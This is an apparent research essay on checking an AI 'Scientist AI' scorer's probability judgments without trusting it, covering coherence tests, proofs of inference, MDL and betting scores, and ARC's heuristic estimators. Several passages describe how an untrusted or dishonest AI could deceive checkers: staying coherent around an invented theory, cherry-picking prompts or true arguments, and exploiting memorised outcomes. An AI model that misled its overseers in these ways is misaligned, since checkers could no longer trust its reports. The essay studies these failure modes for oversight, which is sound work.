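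The test sometimes catches a clear mistake. One question described 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. That is too high because technicians had mostly used slow charging on the older line, whose slowly charged batteries kept their capacity more often. DeepSeek's own answers about the separate lines imply the correct answer, 0.605.

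Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This relationship is partly unavoidable, because when two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong.

A small gap is weaker evidence. Answers with a gap of at most 0.1 were still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model, which is roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error comes from questions that used words like "usually" instead of numbers, which the models had to interpret. But a scorer can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong, as the toxicity example showed. A dishonest scorer could stay coherent by calculating all its answers from an invented theory.

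Training a scorer to be coherent, as Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI's Predictor, could therefore make the test less informative, because the gaps might shrink more than the errors do.

### Which network produced the number?

Suppose scientists agree to use a particular network as their scorer, and someone reports that it gave their theory a high score. That person may have used a different network or made the number up. Cryptography can rule this out. The network's owner first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Each answer then comes with a proof that the committed network produced it from the stated prompt.

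*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built on the sum-check protocol. On one graphics chip, the system proves a run of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. For this model, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5-32B proof is 134.8 MiB, and anyone can check it in 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core, without the weights.

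The proof covers a version of the network that uses only whole numbers. Floating-point results depend on the order of addition, so there is no single result to prove. Rounding to whole numbers loses some accuracy. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models score at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

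Solberg's proofs don't keep the weights secret, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a private model. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with about 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB. By default, each proof covers one token. Anthropic proved the protocol sound in Lean, but only tested the programs that implement it.

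Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such proofs describe a whole-number stand-in for the floating-point model that a company's customers use. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to prove what it served. It matters less for scoring theories, because scientists could agree to use the whole-number version.

Song's alternative, designed to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, leaves the original model unchanged and checks random samples of its computation. With the default settings, a provider could do just under half of the computation wrongly, or replace just under half of the output tokens, without being caught. The method would protect a score poorly, because a score may be only a few digits long and changing one digit could be enough to favour a theory. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks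 only part of the computation, which cuts the proving time to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

A full proof establishes that a particular network, given a particular prompt, answered 0.05. In the Scientist AI's terms, that answer is a communication act, not a fact. The person submitting the score could also try a hundred wordings of the prompt and submit a valid proof for the most favourable one. To prevent this, the scientists would have to fix both the network and the prompt in advance.

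### Proving how often a network is right

Mathematicians can also prove how accurate a network is. The simplest way is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the network works.

They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs. By studying the weights, they found that each network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. They also proved that a network of this design must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. Checking only those gives a much shorter proof. Still shorter proofs replace parts of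 the network with simpler approximations:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Try only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for tightening the bound | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third cuts computation by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points.

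The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves out. Each approximation has a small error. In practice these errors mostly don't accumulate, but a proof that doesn't include the reason must allow for them combining in the worst possible way. In one case, this made the proved bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with more layers.

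Later research has extended the method, but not to anything like a neural scorer. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. For 45% of the networks, it proves an accuracy of at least 95%, and the proof runs three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs.

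Someone still had to devise the proof by hand for each kind of task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. The method gives useful bounds for individual layers of one type in a small story-writing model, but its bounds for the whole model are too weak to be informative.

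These proofs also need an exact definition of the right answer, such as the largest of four numbers. There is no such definition for how well "this patient needs urgent care" fits a set of symptoms. A simulator's likelihood is exactly defined as an average over all possible histories, even when nobody can calculate it. A proof that a network estimates that average accurately would be valuable, but the networks used in physics are far more complicated than the ones in these proofs.

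### Networks that prove their own answers

A user can't tell from a network's average accuracy whether a particular answer is right. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed *self-proving models*, which learn to give an answer and then prove to a separate, sound checker that it is correct. A badly trained network may fail to prove a right answer, but the checker will not accept a wrong one.

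"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" trains a small network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof is the equation 18 − 12 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation shows that any number dividing both 12 and 18 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

Self-proving models cover only tasks for which people already have a sound checker. People have one for scoring an explicit discrete program, through sum-check or the certificates for counting, but not for judging how well an English sentence fits some data.

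In earlier work, published in 2021, Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied *interactive proofs for machine learning*, which let a user check whether a trained predictor is nearly as accurate as the best one of its type. An untrusted party with plenty of data supplies the predictor and answers the checker's questions. The checker has its own random examples with correct labels, but not necessarily enough to train a predictor itself.

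Checking what an untrusted party has learned can provably take much less data than learning it. For one family of simple rules built from thresholds, the number of examples the checker needs grows only with the square root of the number needed for learning. For another broad family of yes-or-no functions, the checker needs only random examples, although the untrusted party has to choose inputs and ask for their labels. There is also a family for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning.

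Unlike coherence tests and cryptographic proofs, this method compares a predictor with the world. But a predictor that is nearly the best of its type can still be bad if every predictor of that type is bad, which is the problem of misspecification again. The checker also needs new examples from the same source. A hospital can collect these for a predictor of urgent cases, and a forecaster can wait for events to happen, but there may never be any for a theory about a single event in the distant past.

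## Can predictions be scored without trusting whoever made them?

Anyone can check how good a weather forecaster's predictions are, without knowing how the forecaster works, by writing down each forecast in advance and comparing it with the weather. Statisticians have turned this idea into three exact methods, based on forecasts, codes and bets. In each, a very small program can check the score, whether the prediction came from a four-line theory, a neural network or a guess.

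### One forecast at a time

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called his approach *prequential*, short for "predictive sequential". Before each observation, the forecaster commits to a probability for every possible outcome. Afterwards, the checker takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome and adds it to the total. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, the total is a penalty in bits. An outcome with a forecast probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and one with 1/4 adds two.

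Under Theory A, the coin is fair, so the forecast for heads is always 1/2 and the total penalty for three heads is 3 bits. Under Theory B, the coin has an unknown chance *p* of heads, and the forecast changes after each toss. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, it is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. For three heads in a row, the forecasts are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the penalties are 1, 0.585 and 0.415, for a total of exactly 2 bits.

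The product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 is 1/4, the marginal likelihood of Theory B. Multiplying a theory's successive predictive probabilities for the observed outcomes always gives its marginal likelihood, because the probability of a sequence is the product of each item's probability given the items before it. The checker can therefore get the marginal likelihood by multiplying three numbers and leave the integral to the forecaster.

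A forecaster who learns too fast can incur a penalty that no later success can make up for. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, considers one who predicts each coin toss using the frequencies so far. After two heads, this forecaster gives tails a probability of zero. If the third toss lands tails, the penalty is infinite.

*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) states that a score may depend only on the outcomes and the forecasts actually issued, not on the strategy behind them. This principle keeps the checker small. The drawback is that the score measures the forecaster rather than the theory, so a good theory scores badly when it is badly applied. The Scientist AI's network would have this problem with quantum physics.

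The trusted base is small but not empty. It includes the record of the outcomes and the evidence that each forecast came first.

### The theory as a code

Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of them. A theory becomes a code that gives each possible data set its own string of 0s and 1s. A program called a decoder turns the string back into the data. The checker runs the decoder, compares the output with the real data and counts the bits.

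The code for Theory A gives each of the eight possible sequences a three-bit string. The code for Theory B can give three heads the string 00, three tails 01, and the six mixed sequences 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011, 1100 and 1101. No string is the beginning of another, so the decoder can always find where one ends. Three heads again take 2 bits under Theory B and 3 under Theory A.

Short strings are in limited supply. The string 00 uses up a quarter of all longer strings, namely those that begin with 00, and a four-bit string uses up a sixteenth. A code with lengths *L* is possible exactly when these shares add up to no more than one:

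Σ 2^(−*L*) ≤ 1

This is the *Kraft inequality*. For Theory B the sum is 2/4 + 6/16 = 7/8. It falls short of 1 because a probability of 1/12 corresponds to 3.58 bits, which has to be rounded up to 4 since a string must have a whole number of bits. Apart from rounding, a code length of *L* bits and a probability of 2^(−*L*) are equivalent.

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe a code that doesn't need a prior. It first scores each sequence by its probability under the value of *p* that fits it best. Three heads scores 1, each mixed sequence scores 4/27, and the eight scores add up to 26/9. Dividing each score by 26/9 gives a valid code. Three heads then takes 1.53 bits instead of 2, while a mixed sequence takes 4.29 instead of 3.58. A more flexible theory, one that could fit more sequences well, would have a larger total to divide by, so it would need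 more bits for a sequence it fits equally well.

### Betting against a theory

Glenn Shafer wants to replace the usual statistical tests with bets. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), he proposes letting a sceptic buy any payoff at its expected value under the theory being tested. If the theory is right, the prices are fair and the sceptic has no reliable way to make money. The factor by which the sceptic's money grows measures the evidence against the theory.

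Suppose a sceptic with 1 unit bets against the fair coin, dividing the money according to Theory B's forecasts. At fair odds, a winning stake doubles. On the first toss the sceptic puts half the money on heads and half on tails, and so has 1 unit whatever happens. The next two tosses land heads. The sceptic puts 2/3 of a unit on heads for the second toss, which becomes 4/3, and then 3/4 of that, or 1 unit, on heads for the third, which becomes 2. The money has doubled, and the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, 1/4 and 1/8, is also 2.

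That is weak evidence. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls such a result an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 by betting against a true hypothesis is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting goes on. A sceptic can therefore look at the results at any point and choose whether to stop or continue. Doing this with ordinary tests is a well-known cause of false discoveries. The paper cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to it.

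If the hypothesis is only that the coin has some fixed bias, the same price must be fair for every possible bias. The sceptic then can't win anything from three heads, because a coin that always lands heads would be certain to produce them.

Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that there are endless possible bets, and asks for real cases in which the aims of the study justify the choice of bet. A sceptic who bet on tails would have lost money, but that loss would not have been evidence that the coin is fair. When two explicit theories compete, though, the obvious bet is the ratio of their probabilities. If the rival theory is right, no other bet makes the money grow faster in the long run.

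### Why the total must not exceed one

All three methods require the probabilities of all possible data to total at most one. Adding the line `score(8)` to Theory A is a simple example of likelihood hacking. It gives each of the eight sequences a "probability" of 1.

As a code, this would give every sequence a length of zero bits, but no decoder could turn the same empty string into eight different sequences. As a bet, it would pay 8 units whatever happened, so its fair price would be 8 units and a sceptic who paid that would break even. As a series of forecasts, it would have to give heads and tails each a probability of 1 on every toss. The checker would add these, get 2, and reject the forecast.

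For 1,000 tosses, this last check takes 1,000 additions instead of a sum over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. Unlike SafeStan, the checker never reads the program. For continuous measurements, the forecaster can choose from a fixed list of distributions known to integrate to one.

Grünwald and Roos allow the probabilities to total less than one, and assign the missing probability to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. They write that totals above one "have no place in MDL" (minimum description length).

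### Getting bits back

Latent variables are a problem for codes because the obvious code wastes bits. In the version of Theory B where *p* is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, three heads score 3/16, which corresponds to 2.415 bits. The obvious code sends a value of *p* and then the tosses. Sending 3/4 takes 1.585 bits and three heads then take 1.245, for a total of 2.830. The total is higher because the sender could have sent the same tosses with either of the other values of *p*, so three different strings stand for the same data.

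*Bits-back coding* recovers the waste. The sender usually has more data to send, and uses the next few bits of it to choose *p*, so that each value is chosen with its posterior probability. The receiver decodes *p* and the tosses, then works out which bits led to that choice, so the sender doesn't have to send those bits separately.

| Value of *p* | Bits sent | Bits recovered | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
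| 3/4 | 2.830 | 0.415 | 2.415 |
| 1/2 | 4.585 | 2.170 | 2.415 |
| 1/4 | 7.585 | 5.170 | 2.415 |

The net message length is the marginal likelihood in bits, whichever value the sender chooses. If the sender gets the posterior wrong and chooses all three values equally often, the average net length rises to 3.415 bits. Poor inference can therefore make a theory look worse but, on average, never better.

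Bits back coding was a thought experiment in the early 1990s, and *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) made it work on real data. The first item has no earlier message to take bits from, so the sender starts with a supply of random bits. *Bit-Swap* (2019) leaves these starting bits out of its net figure. A checker should count them, because otherwise an untrusted sender could choose ones that lead to a convenient value of *p*. A long chain of observations needs this starting supply only once.

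### Data the forecaster has already seen

A language model that has already read the results of the three tosses can forecast heads with probability 0.99 each time. Its forecasts are properly normalised, its penalty is 0.04 bits, and betting on them against the fair coin turns 1 unit into 7.8. Codes have the same weakness. Grünwald points out that someone who has seen the data can encode them as the string "1" and give no string to any other data.

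*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that when researchers test a language model's forecasts on past events, the model may recall the outcome from its training data. Telling it to use only what people knew at the time is no safeguard, since models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. Web searches with a date filter also let later information through. The paper's remedy is to break the model's reasoning into separate claims and keep only those verified as available at the time. This removes later information from the stated reasons, but I would not rely on it against a dishonest forecaster, whose probabilities could still reflect something the reasons leave out.

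### Counting the decoder

Another defence, based on description length, is to add the size of the decoder to the score. A network that has memorised the data stores them in its weights, which count towards that size.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) found that large language models could compete with standard compression software, even on images and sound, which were not in their training data. If the model's own size is added to that of the compressed data, however, the best model size depends on how much data there is. In tests on Wikipedia text in *L3TC* (2024), Llama2-13B used 75% fewer bits than gzip, a standard compression program, when its own size was ignored. With model sizes included, large pretrained models needed between 48% and 14,000% of the size of the original text, and gzip needed about a third. (At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up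 140 gigabytes, which is 14,000% of a gigabyte of text.) A network with 3.2 million parameters did best, using 48% fewer bits than gzip.

*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) likewise found that networks with a few million parameters compressed text, images and sound better than standard software, with the size of the network counted as part of the compressed data.

Most scientific data sets are far smaller than a language model, so counting the decoder's size would exclude large networks as scorers and favour short explicit programs. Even a short program needs enough data to save more bits than its own length. On three tosses, Theory B saves one bit, and no program is that short. On 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, Theory A needs 1,000 bits and Theory B about 474, a saving of 526 bits, or the length of about 65 characters of code.

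People must also fix the programming language in advance, or an author could invent one in which a favourite theory is a single symbol. No program can find the shortest description of every data set, so a checker can confirm that a theory achieves a certain length but can't rule out that its rival could achieve a shorter one.

A decoder doesn't need to include a network's weights if it trains the network as it decodes. It then contains only the training program, which starts with an untrained network, decodes some data, trains the network on them and uses the updated network to decode more. The extra bits needed to encode the early data, before the network predicts well, replace the bits that would have stored the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this a useful but "not rigorous" way to measure what a network has learned, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026)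 has since proved a version of it. But the checker has to repeat the whole training run and get exactly the same numbers, which is hard for a small program to do.

### Waiting for new data

The surest protection against memorised answers is to forecast events that haven't happened yet, but this can take a long time. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a sceptic who knows this and bets against a forecast that the coin is fair needs about 19 tosses to turn 1 unit into 1,000. If it lands heads 55% of the time, the sceptic needs about 1,400 tosses, which would take about 1,400 years at one toss a year.

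Someone also has to keep a record of every bet. Shafer describes a scientist who risks $1 on each of 20 possible causes, loses 19 times and wins $20 on the last. The last bet looks like a twentyfold gain if it is reported alone, but the scientist has spent $20 in total to win $20.

### Good forecasts, unknown reasons

Even a perfect forecasting record doesn't show why the forecasts were right. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes that well-calibrated forecasts need not come from a single coherent theory. Very different theories can also make identical forecasts.

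An urn holds one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and adds another with the same mark. The chance of heads is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. Theory B makes the same forecasts after these and all other sequences, so all three methods will always give the two theories equal scores. Yet in Theory B the coin has a fixed bias that the tosses gradually reveal, while in the urn each draw changes the odds of the next.

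The difference matters as soon as someone intervenes. Under Theory B, placing the coin heads up by hand leaves the chance of heads on the next toss at 1/2, whereas under the other theory, deliberately picking out the "heads" ball and adding another raises the chance on the next draw to 2/3. Only forecasts about such interventions could distinguish the two theories, and the Scientist AI would need to get those forecasts right whenever it judged whether an action would do harm.

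## Why does the de Bruijn criterion fit probabilistic judgment poorly?

A checker can confirm that Theory B, the coin with an unknown chance *p* of heads, has a posterior of 2/3 after three heads in a row. But it confirms only that this figure follows from the data, theories and priors it was given, so someone who relies on the figure can still go badly wrong. A proof also depends on its inputs, but with probabilities far more of the risk comes from the inputs.

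### Evidence left out

Suppose someone tosses the coin six times, gets three heads and then three tails, and submits only the heads. The checker accepts a posterior of 2/3 for Theory B, which is correctly calculated from those three tosses. On all six tosses, Theory B scores 1/140 and Theory A, the fair coin, scores 1/64, so the posterior of Theory B is only 0.31.

Proofs don't have this problem, because new facts can't undo a valid proof. A proof checker can therefore ignore everything outside the proof, which is one reason it can be small.

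In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out a "requirement of total evidence", under which anyone who uses a probability to guide their beliefs or bets must base it on all the relevant evidence they have. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, likewise takes the overall support for a hypothesis to be its probability in light of the total evidence. A checker can't tell whether a submission meets this requirement, because it has no access to evidence that someone left out.

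The best reply draws on Carnap's *On Inductive Logic*, which treats the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as a logical relation between two sentences. "Theory B has probability 2/3 given these priors and three heads" describes such a relation, so later tosses don't make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap placed the requirement of total evidence in the methodology of induction. A checker could certify the relation and leave people to make sure the evidence is complete.

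A checker can do a little of the second job. For example, SafeStan's single-use rule stops an author from quietly skipping an inconvenient data point. But someone still has to make sure all six tosses are in the file.

### Theories left out

Adding Theory C, the two-headed coin, cut the posterior of Theory B from 2/3 to 2/11, although the first calculation contained no arithmetical error.

To allow for missing theories, philosophers of science add a *catch-all* hypothesis, that none of the listed theories is right. Bayes' rule then needs the catch-all's likelihood, and "something else is going on" doesn't give three heads any particular probability. All we know is that the likelihood *L* lies between 0 and 1. If Theory A, Theory B and the catch-all each have a prior of 1/3, the posterior of Theory B is

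(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + *L*)

which is 2/3 if *L* is 0 and 2/11 if *L* is 1. Theory C was therefore the worst case, since no other rival with the same prior could have lowered the posterior further.

A checker could certify this range. If the user gives the catch-all a prior of only 1%, the posterior of Theory B lies between 0.63 and 0.67, which is quite informative. But the range becomes useless with more data. For 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, Theory B gives the data a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁷⁴, so a catch-all with a 1% prior and a likelihood of 1 would leave Theory B with almost no posterior probability.

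In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fit their evidence as well as the theories they accepted, and that later scientists adopted some of these alternatives. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. An AI that proposed thousands of theories would probably miss fewer alternatives, but a checker could not confirm that it had missed none.

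Comparing two named theories doesn't require a complete list of theories. Theory B makes three heads twice as probable as Theory A does, whether or not Theory C is on the list. That ratio may be enough for a scientist deciding which of the two to investigate, but the Scientist AI's guardrail needs the probability of harm itself.

### When every theory is wrong

A correct ratio can also mislead. Suppose one theory is that a coin lands heads 40% of the time, another is that it lands heads 60% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.5 in favour of the 60% theory, and each tail divides it by 1.5. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a surplus of around 30 heads or tails is normal. If there are 516 heads and 484 tails, the ratio is 1.5³², or about 430,000. With equal priors, the 60% theory then has a posterior probability of 99.9998%.

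Both theories are normalised and the arithmetic is right, so a checker would accept the result. Another 1,000 tosses might give the 40% theory just as large an advantage. More data doesn't help, because the typical surplus grows with the number of tosses, and so does the misplaced confidence.

This is misspecification, and it can occur in ordinary statistics. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) studies linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. The standard model assumes that the noise has the same spread everywhere, but in the paper's data the spread varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to models with more and more dimensions. Normally, more data should help Bayesian inference find the best model available.

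Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power, called the learning rate, estimated from the data. A learning rate below 1 reduces the effect of the evidence on the posterior. In the coin example, a learning rate of 0.1 would reduce the ratio from 430,000 to 3.7 and the posterior from 99.9998% to 79%. A checker could easily apply the power, but it would have to check that the probabilities sum to 1 before doing so, because 0.6^0.1 and 0.4^0.1 sum to 1.86.

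Grünwald and van Ommen call their results "quite encouraging", but statisticians have proposed many other repairs. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several, including coarsening the data and using only a summary of them. Someone has to choose a repair before a checker can apply it.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that Bayes' rule only divides probability among the theories it is given, so it doesn't test whether any of them fits the data. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) explains that Gelman wants statisticians to build models with Bayesian methods and then try hard to falsify them.

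This works for the coin. The 60% theory predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15. The observed 516 is more than five standard deviations too low, and the 40% theory fits even worse. A checker could confirm this calculation as easily as it confirmed the posterior. But a theory can pass one test and fail another. If a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the theory that its tosses were fair and independent would pass a test that only counted heads but fail one that examined their order.

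### Priors and data

One old proposal for choosing a prior, the principle of indifference, is to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Applying it to the eight possible sequences of three tosses gives each a probability of 1/8, which is Theory A, while applying it to the values of *p* gives Theory B.

Carnap found a whole family of rules between the two, the "continuum" that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* covers. For a coin, the probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is

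(*h* + λ/2) / (*n* + λ)

where λ is any positive number. Theory B is the rule with λ = 2. Larger values of λ mean learning more slowly from the tosses, and as λ grows the forecasts approach Theory A's constant 1/2. With λ = 10, three heads score

1/2 × 6/11 × 7/12 = 7/44

and the posterior against Theory A is 56%, down from 67%. All these rules obey the laws of probability, so a checker has no grounds for preferring one.

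People also have to decide how to record what they observed. The entry "heads, heads, heads" could describe the only three tosses, or a streak that someone noticed in a longer series. Suppose a person tosses the coin five times and reports a run of three heads whenever there is one. The probability of such a report is 1/4 under Theory A and 7/20 under Theory B, so the report favours Theory B by only 1.4 to one, although the entry in the file is the same as before.

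The Scientist AI would have to make similar choices when sorting its sources into reports and facts, and a checker would have to accept whichever version it received.

Mathematicians also make unchecked choices. They choose axioms, and a kernel can't check whether a formal theorem means what its authors intended. But mathematicians make few of these choices and reuse them constantly. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed only Lean's standard axioms and one short statement that experts had already vetted. Each scientific theory, by contrast, comes with its own priors, noise assumptions and data file.

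A conditional certificate, of the form "if the program, data and priors are as stated, the score is 1/4", is still useful. It rules out bonus terms and miscalculated integrals, so people can focus on questioning the assumptions.

### Arguments that guess

In these examples, the inputs are uncertain but the reasoning from them is exact. Mathematicians also use inexact reasoning, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether a program could evaluate such arguments. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict the behaviour of AI systems.

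Their first example is the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If we treat "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln *N*)², so there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*. The *presumption of independence* is the rule of multiplying probabilities this way until someone points out a connection between the events.

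The same argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many primes *x* for which *x* + 1 is also prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and the probability drops to 0. For twin primes, the known connections together raise the estimate by only about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out an unknown connection that changes it completely.

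Christiano and colleagues propose a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns an estimate of the statement's probability. A single proof settles a question, but the estimator needs a set of arguments because a later one can change the effect of an earlier one.

An estimator like this could in principle score theories whose marginal likelihoods nobody can calculate. One of the paper's examples is a small circuit that takes three random coin tosses as input. The probability that it outputs 1 is the same kind of quantity as the marginal likelihood of a coin program. The output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. If each of these is 1 with probability 3/8 and they are independent, the answer is

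3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 ≈ 0.47

In fact, the two values depend on a shared toss, and the true probability is 0.25. A good estimator would correct its estimate once given an argument that includes this dependence.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, and knew of no estimator with all of them. For example, if someone proves that a quantity can't be negative, the estimate shouldn't be negative. Their best attempt at an estimator fails this test. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and *Y* has a correlation of 0.9 with both *X* and *Z*. If nobody has worked out the correlation between *X* and *Z*, the estimator uses 0. It then estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although the average of a square can't be negative.

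### True arguments that mislead

An untrusted AI could mislead a heuristic estimator without writing anything false. Suppose the estimator has to estimate *A* + *B* + *C*, where each is either 1 or −1. With no information, its estimate is 0. The AI proves that *A* is 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse. With a longer sum, the AI could prove the value of every positive term and omit the rest. The requirement of total evidence therefore matters even in pure mathematics.

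Letting an opponent choose arguments too doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the total is 0. Two debaters take turns revealing one term each, one trying to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. Each round adds 2 and subtracts 1, so after 100 rounds the estimate is 100, although both debaters have revealed only true values and had the same number of turns.

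Christiano and colleagues define a kind of soundness for estimators that is much weaker than a proof checker's. It requires that arguments never drive the probability of a true statement towards zero in a way that no further argument can reverse. They expect even this to be difficult or impossible to prove for any interesting estimator. Some bad estimators are also sound in this sense. For example, an estimator that always followed the longest argument would qualify, because a longer argument could always change its estimate. This kind of soundness also doesn't show whether the current estimate is right.

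In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) explored another standard, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digits are known, each is estimated at 4.5, so the estimated sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and once all 20 digits are known, the sum is 78. The original estimate was 12 too high, but that is acceptable if nothing known at the start suggested an overestimate.

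One way to make this precise is to require that the errors average out over many problems. But in one of the paper's two test problems, using a simple linear formula to calculate an estimate that meets this requirement is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center accepts these weaker standards because it considers proofs about large neural networks unworkable. Even for very small networks, worst-case bounds weakened the guarantees that Gross and colleagues proved. The center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports that a heuristic estimate for the same kind of network came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

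The same post suggests measuring an explanation in bits, much as minimum description length measures a theory. In its example, a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits of surprise. The circuit's last step is an "or", which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs. Including this fact in the explanation adds 1 bit but lowers the total to about 107. The two halves of the circuit are also exact opposites, and including that lowers the total to 23, because "*X* or not *X*" is always true. A lower total means a better explanation, but calculating the total doesn't show that no better explanation exists.

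In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an estimator can predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions have a common cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

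ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation, even though the explanation looks like a certificate. One reason is that the accuracy guarantee would apply on average over the randomness of training. This may suit a developer who produces the explanation while training the network, but it would not protect someone who received the explanation from an untrusted AI.

The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track approximate statistics from layer to layer instead of running examples through the network. They proved that for wide networks of fixed depth, when high accuracy is needed, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than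 100 times as efficient. However, the theorem holds only on average over random weights, and the networks were untrained. Jacob Hilton of ARC reported in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using the internals of small language models did better than naive sampling but worse than other methods that don't use them.

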